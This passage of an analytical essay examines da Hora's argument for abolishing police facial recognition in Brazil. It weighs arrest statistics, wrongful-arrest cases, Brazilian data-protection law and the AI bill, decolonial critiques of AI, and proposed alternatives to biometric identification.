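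The premise about wider use implies a prediction about institutions, and the record is mixed. In *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found the most errors for darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year. Exposing the errors had led Microsoft to reduce its error rate for that group from about 21% to under 2%, and IBM to reduce its rate from about 35% to 17%.

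In 2020, IBM also gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a national law. Da Hora linked these decisions to questions researchers had raised, though the thesis overstates Microsoft's decision by saying the company stopped developing the software. In these cases, research on bias helped critics restrict a technology, which is the opposite of what da Hora fears.

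Yet an objection based only on error rates loses its force when the rates fall. A police chief could cite Microsoft's improved figures as a reason to buy, even though they measure only how well a program guesses gender, not whether anyone needs it to. Da Hora writes that improvement "can become entrenchment". This cautious claim is plausible, but the paper gives no example of an agency that expanded its system after making it fairer, so how often this happens is unclear.

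### Joining anthropology and computer science

One response to ethics that begins only after engineers have chosen a task is to involve other people earlier. In *Recognition under suspicion*, Marini, da Hora and Avila (2025) propose an alliance between anthropologists and computer scientists to study facial recognition from within. They use actor-network theory, which traces how people and objects produce a result together, to study how machine learning produces knowledge. A researcher using this approach to investigate a false match would examine the camera, the photo archive, the threshold and the officer as well as the algorithm.

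Marini and colleagues want the two disciplines to reconsider what ethics is and what responsible practice requires of people who develop and apply algorithms. They also want to examine how people consciously limit the place of ethics in that work. They mainly criticize the habit of reducing ethics to a technology's direct, visible effects, such as a wrongful arrest. The decision, years earlier, to have a camera search for suspects at all is much harder to see.

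The alliance is more constructive than refusal, because an anthropologist could object before a team had settled what to build. But it also carries the danger that da Hora sees in bias mitigation, because a laboratory could hire an anthropologist, carry on as planned and look more responsible. The alliance would need some power to change or stop a project as well as describe it.

### From mitigating bias to refusal

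Da Hora used to describe this research in the field's terms. The early Stanford CCSRE profile lists the subject as "Fairness and Ethics in AI", and da Hora writes of "exploring and mitigating biases" in the A+ Alliance entry. By June 2026, da Hora was calling efforts to optimise accuracy, calibration or documentation "structurally insufficient".

This was only a partial reversal. The 2021 thesis already describes algorithmic racism as a structural problem rather than a technical one. It also anticipates the later argument about faces. Da Hora objects that early programmers turned their own understanding of faces into formulas, which narrowed how a face could be analysed, even though people see faces in many ways. But in the thesis da Hora still treats AI ethics as useful, describing it as the field that investigates how technology reproduces colonial patterns and proposing to combine it with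 decolonial analysis.

In the 2022 column, da Hora criticised ethics work for trying to keep harmful technologies. The 2025 essay rejected repairing predictive systems altogether, arguing that their basic purpose is to perpetuate existing patterns of power. The tone softened in January 2026, when da Hora wrote that the task was not only to "corrigir viés" (correct bias) and declined to give a final verdict on computer vision. Five months later, the FAccT paper called for abolition. Da Hora's diagnosis changed little over these years, but the proposed remedy shifted from reforming the field to refusing one of its products.

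Even then, da Hora called research on biased data and unequal errors "necessary" and said the paper built on it. The two judgements are compatible if the research provides necessary evidence but is not a sufficient remedy. That evidence needs to be cited carefully. The thesis reports a 93.6% error rate for Microsoft's software on Black faces, but in *Gender Shades* that figure was the share of the software's errors that involved darker-skinned people.

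In the thesis, da Hora also distinguished systems to which people present their faces from surveillance cameras that identify people without their knowledge. This distinction would answer the objection about unlocking a phone, but it plays little part in the later argument.

### Other decolonial writers on AI

Not all decolonial writers conclude in favour of refusal. The definition of algorithmic racism that da Hora used in 2021 comes from Tarcízio Silva, who wrote one of the first systematic Brazilian books on the subject. Both argue that apparent neutrality makes racism in technology harder to identify. In *Colonialidade difusa no aprendizado de máquina*, Silva looks for coloniality in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. In the interview *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*, Silva also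 discusses the tensions between regulation, activism and epistemic justice, and the room for resistance in the system's gaps. Da Hora's distinctive claim is that the harm lies in converting a face into numbers, so better labels cannot remove it.

*Technofeudalism and Digital Colonialism* similarly argues that AI keeps the Global South subordinate in the global division of labour and knowledge. It recommends technological sovereignty and an "algorithmic ethics" committed to equity. Its author thus sees ethics as part of the remedy, provided that the South has more control over the technology.

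The best-known work in this area is "Decolonial AI" (2020) by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, the London AI company. The paper has a stronger geographic argument than da Hora's because it describes specific relations between places. One is "beta-testing", in which companies try out systems on people in poorer countries with weaker legal protection. The paper's example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. Mohamed, Png and Isaac want AI researchers to become more critical of their own methods, learn from the people they usually instruct, and build new political communities. Da Hora's earlier work would fit within this programme for changing the field.

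The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to much decolonial theory. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), he argues that decolonisation once meant ending colonial rule, and that scholars have stretched it to cover any idea or institution with a colonial past. In his view, this denies the agency of Africans who adapted modern ideas and made them their own. Táíwò does not discuss software, but his objection applies to da Hora's statement that eugenic origins mark machine learning "de maneira indelével" (indelibly), which would mean that Brazilian engineers who adapted these methods could not remove the mark and could only pass it on.

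Da Hora would have to answer from another part of the same essay, where she treats code as a text that people can rewrite. This view gives Brazilian engineers the agency Táíwò defends. It also means that being written in California or Brussels does not by itself make a tool or principle unfit for Brazil. A critic has to show which of its assumptions fails in Brazil and whom it harms, as one can with an audit that has no category for pardo people.

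## What da Hora counts as AI risk and who is held responsible

For da Hora, AI risk is harm that already happens when institutions act on a proxy that the person it represents cannot contest. A proxy is a numerical stand-in for someone, such as a facial embedding or a risk score. The main example in the FAccT paper is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial recognition match. An officer showed Williams the surveillance image, and he said it wasn't him. According to da Hora, the officer replied, "The computer says it's you." Police held him for thirty hours. A better system might have avoided the false match, but once police had the match, they gave it more weight than Williams's denial.

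### From faces to credit and hiring

Da Hora extends this account to any system that turns people into numbers for an institution to act on, such as predictive policing, which assigns risk scores to squares on a map. The paper also mentions credit scoring and automated hiring but doesn't work through them. The seamstress's loan application illustrates credit scoring. For hiring, suppose a woman leaves work for two years to care for her mother, and an employer's software lowers her score because of the gap. The gap is real, so she has no error to report, but she would want to dispute the rule that a gap makes her a worse worker.

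Brazilian law offers less protection than da Hora's position requires. Article 20 of the data protection law, the LGPD, lets people request a review of decisions that a computer makes alone, including those about credit and work. But a reviewer can apply the same rule about gaps and reach the same answer. People whom police cameras flag have even less protection, because Article 4 excludes public security from the law. Da Hora writes that people have no way to contest the terms on which institutions convert them into data. That is close to true for policing, though in hiring and credit people can at least challenge the result.

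Da Hora also counts some accurate uses of facial recognition as harmful. In *Surveillance Algorithms*, a journalistic report on facial recognition in Brazil, da Hora says police have used it to monitor supporters' groups, protests and street Carnival parades. This discourages protest at least as much when the cameras identify people correctly as when they misidentify them. The Brazilian state has often met protest with violence, and the military dictatorship used surveillance for authoritarian ends.

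Da Hora has made no known statement on superintelligence or human extinction, so it is unclear whether da Hora thinks extinction is likely, unlikely or a distraction. A talk by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at Museu do Amanhã in Rio in May 2023 would have been an occasion to comment. Altman called AI an "unstoppable revolution", according to Cintra in *Five Highlights from the Meeting with Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI*, an account from the foundation that invited him. Da Hora spoke about generative AI and education at another event that month. RNP's *Experts discuss the impact of generative AI on education* (2023) reports that da Hora asked what kind of thought and reasoning people want to preserve, now that children prefer moving things on a screen to holding a pencil.

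### What the arrest figures show

In the FAccT paper, da Hora reports that 90.5% of the people Brazilian police arrested using facial recognition between March and October 2019 were Black. The figure comes from a network of public security observatories coordinated by CESeC, a Rio research centre on crime and policing. The network counted 151 arrests, and the percentage covers only the people whose race the network could establish. "Black" includes people classified as pardo, as is usual in Brazilian statistics. About half of the arrests took place in Bahia, where roughly four in five residents are Black in this sense, so the figure partly reflects where police first installed the cameras.

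Later accounts repeat the figure loosely. Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition* limits it to people accused of non-violent crimes, while *Surveillance Algorithms* states it in the present tense, as if it described current arrests.

The figure also includes correct arrests of people with valid warrants as well as mistaken ones. Thallita Lima, who coordinates research at CESeC's monitoring project O Panóptico, explains in *Surveillance Algorithms* that the cameras search for people with outstanding warrants. If most people on that list are Black, even a system that made no mistakes would lead mainly to the arrest of Black people. This supports da Hora's view that accuracy is not a sufficient defence. But the disparity would come from the warrant list and the placement of cameras, and it would remain even if officers did the matching by eye.

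There are fewer counts of errors. Bellini and Carniel, in *Tecnologias de controle e a produção da humanidade*, report that seven of the 11 people police arrested using the technology at Rio's Maracanã stadium in 2019 had been misidentified. That share is alarming, but 11 arrests are too few to estimate a national error rate.

Da Hora also writes that 81% of unjust arrests in Rio based on photographic recognition involved Black people. In photographic recognition, a victim or witness picks a suspect out of photographs, which requires no software. The figure is therefore better evidence of how police identified suspects before they had facial recognition. Public defenders found 90 wrongful arrests of this kind between 2012 and 2020, 73 of them in Rio. Of the 79 people whose race they knew, 81% were Black, so the percentage isn't for Rio alone. Da Hora labels the practice correctly but places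 the figure directly after the one for facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Public face biometrics increase in Brazil scrutinized for biases, rights impact* goes further and describes a very similar finding by public defenders as being about facial recognition.

Da Hora says that police in the United States have wrongfully arrested at least eight people after false matches, "all of them Black", and cites a 2016 Georgetown Law report. The three people da Hora names, Williams, Porcha Woodruff and Alonzo Sawyer, are Black, but police arrested them between 2020 and 2023, so the report can't be the source. The total matches a count that the *Washington Post* published in January 2025, but the claim that all were Black is wrong. In 2024, the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, listed seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people.

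Newer Brazilian data mostly describe how far facial recognition has spread. *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Rodrigues, 2025) reports that CESeC and the federal public defenders' office released a national survey in May 2025. Carmo's slides for the Chamber of Deputies put the survey's totals at 337 active projects and 81 million people potentially under surveillance, or about two in five Brazilians. Da Hora's June 2026 paper still relies on the 2019 arrest figure, which cannot show whether the Black share of arrests has changed since the cameras spread.

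### Who answers for a false match

José Domingos Leitão, a 52-year-old bricklayer, lived in Ilha Grande, in the north-eastern state of Piauí. On the day someone robbed a department store in Brasília, more than 2,000 km away, he was building a wall at his neighbour's house. The identification institute of Brasília's civil police linked an image of the robber to Leitão's photograph in a national registry of individuals. Bellini and Carniel recount that the institute's report led to a warrant, and that police arrested Leitão, flew him to Brasília and held him for three days.

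Da Hora places responsibility with the institution that builds the database, sets the threshold and acts on the match. In Leitão's case, someone decided that police could search a civil registry, which made people with no criminal record possible suspects in a robbery. Someone also decided how much resemblance was enough for a match. Officials then treated the resemblance as grounds for arrest, although his neighbour could have told them where he had been. Blaming only the computer would be misleading because people made all of these decisions.

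This account is less useful for dividing blame among those involved. Da Hora calls the responsible party "the institutional pipeline", and for predictive policing she lists the police department, the vendor and the city administration together. In Leitão's case, the institute that matched his photograph could say it had only supplied a lead, and the officers who arrested him could say they were carrying out a warrant.

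Article 37 of Brazil's constitution partly addresses this by making the state liable for damage its agents cause. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), whose title misdates a 2023 bill, argues that this covers wrongful arrests after facial recognition. The liability is strict, so a victim does not have to prove that a particular official was careless. But compensation comes after the arrest, and da Hora wants people to be able to say "this is not me" and have it count at the time.

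### Weak oversight and the AI bill

Bellini and Carniel credit Luca Belli and da Hora (2023) with the argument that Brazil puts AI into policing with too little oversight, but the joint work they cite is a newspaper article about ChatGPT. Belli did write about police technology with Gaspar and Zingales in *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil*, which describes almost forty cities that began using facial recognition in a legislative vacuum. The credit to da Hora may therefore be a mix-up, but da Hora does hold the view, and says in *Surveillance Algorithms* that the lack of regulation and the opaque use of these systems by police make the risks worse.

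The extent of the legal vacuum is disputed. The LGPD leaves public security to a separate law, which Congress had not passed by late 2025. Transparência Brasil argues that the LGPD's general principles apply anyway, and cites a technical note from the national data protection authority that takes the same view. If so, police would have to show that each use has a defined purpose and is necessary. But according to *Surveillance Algorithms*, the authority has no direct power over security projects, so it is unclear who would enforce this requirement.

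Digital rights activists launched the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get my face out of your sights") in May 2022, and da Hora has joined its call for a ban on facial recognition in public security. The campaign's booklet, from Fundação Heinrich Böll (2023), also lists uses outside policing, including cameras on buses that failed to recognise students whose appearance had changed and the "proof of life" that pensioners must give to keep their payments. These uses fit da Hora's broader account of risk, since a pensioner can lose her income over a failed match even if nobody suspects her of a crime.

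Da Hora also worked with the human rights organisation Conectas on a more moderate project, *De Olho nos Vigilantes* (2025), in which INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, sets out principles for assessing police facial recognition. Such principles assume that police will use the technology, which is hard to reconcile with the abolition da Hora demanded nine months later. They could still limit the harm until the technology is banned, but the 2026 paper does not discuss this.

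Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would not ban police use of facial recognition. The version the Senate approved in December 2024 classes facial recognition in public spaces as an "excessive risk", but according to Transparência Brasil, the exceptions in Article 13 cover every current police use. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who is steering the bill through the Chamber of Deputies, nevertheless called the Senate's text too restrictive. In December 2025, Transparência Brasil, the campaign and a coalition of digital rights groups asked him to reconsider and add controls. At the latest confirmed stage, the Chamber had not yet voted on the bill.

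Da Hora has made no documented statement on the bill, and joining the campaign does not amount to one. But the bill's history illustrates da Hora's complaint about who makes the rules. In 2022, the Senate appointed 18 jurists to advise on regulating AI, and IRIS points out that none of them was Black.

### Refusal and its alternatives

Da Hora rejects facial embeddings as a basis for rights, access or suspicion. The paper connects this position to Martinican writer Édouard Glissant's "right to opacity", the right not to be made transparent and comparable on someone else's terms. Da Hora then suggests what institutions could use instead.

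One option is a digital credential. A public agency signs a statement, for example that the holder is over 65, and she keeps it on her phone. A bus company checks the signature and learns that she is over 65, without her name or a scan of her face. Access to phones and the internet is a problem, though. IRIS reports that families in some traditional communities in Brazilian cities share a single device, and cites a survey in which poorer Brazilians had internet access only until the 23rd of the month. A printed code or a card would help, but she would still have to prove who she is to get one.

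Da Hora also suggests that communities vouch for their members. This would most help people who lack documents such as a birth certificate, since a neighbour could vouch for them instead. Even Aadhaar, the Indian biometric system that da Hora criticises for making welfare depend on whether a machine can read a person's body, lets approved "introducers" vouch for people without papers. But communities also exclude people. A woman who has fled a violent husband may know nobody in her new neighbourhood, and an armed group that controls a favela could decide whom the neighbours vouch for. Da Hora describes such networks as accountable to the communities they serve, but whether they are depends on who runs them.

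The last proposal is to separate services from biometrics and check people's identity in person or by methods they consent to. A clerk can compare a pensioner with her identity card without computing anything. An identity card also ended the detention of Gildeane Taislane Santos, a young Black woman whom military police took from a festival in Aracaju in November 2023 after a false match. *Surveillance Algorithms* recounts that officers took her phone, smashed her glass and drove her to the station. She had left her card at home and could not convince them until her parents brought it, and someone with no card might have been held much longer.

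Each of these methods would shut some people out if a government made it the only one. An agency could offer several without contradicting the paper, so that someone without a phone could show a document and someone without a document could bring a witness. But all of them check a claim a person makes about herself. They can't identify a stranger in a video for police, so in criminal investigations refusal means giving up that capability without a replacement.

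### The public-safety objection

That loss matters in a country with about 38,000 violent deaths in 2024. Residents of poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods are among the most likely victims, so the people da Hora wants to protect from cameras also have reason to want killers caught. Da Hora replies that exceptional cases, such as a missing child, serve to justify permanent surveillance, and that the people who build the infrastructure do not live under it.

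Brazilian practice supports the point about exceptional cases. Police mostly use the cameras to find people with warrants. *Reconhecimento Facial* (2026), by Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues, who work for Rio's military police, is about how effective the technology is for that force in arresting fugitives. Among the few states that supplied data to a study cited in *Surveillance Algorithms*, Bahia reported the most arrests, and more than half of them were for minor crimes.

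The systems are also expensive. Bahia's will cost about $126 million through July 2026, and São Paulo's Smart Sampa costs 10 million reais a month, according to slides shown to a committee of the Câmara dos Deputados. Lima says crime in Salvador, Bahia's capital, has not improved. Crime might have been worse without the cameras, but a government that scans whole cities should have to show a benefit. Lima says too little information is public to tell whether the systems work.

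Da Hora's point about who decides is a weaker argument for abolition. If the residents of a favela voted for cameras, chose the threshold and could switch the system off, they would control the technology that watches them, and most of the complaint about unequal power would disappear. The paper would still reject the cameras, because it denies that any institution should have the authority to turn faces into data. Unequal power cannot justify that conclusion, so da Hora has to rely on the claim that turning faces into data is violent in itself.

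### Unlocking one's own phone

Whether refusal covers unlocking a phone depends on which passage of the paper is read as the definition. In one passage, da Hora rejects the vector as a valid substitute for personhood, which seems to cover phone unlocking too. Elsewhere, da Hora writes that the wrong lies in forcing people to become legible to a system when the stakes are unequal, not in identification itself. By that standard, unlocking a phone is acceptable because no institution acts on the result.

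The narrower reading is better because da Hora criticizes institutions throughout, and one of the alternatives allows checks by consent. It also gives a sensible result when a pensioner uses the same phone for her proof of life. Her income then depends on the match, so da Hora's objection applies unless the pensioner has another way to prove she is alive.
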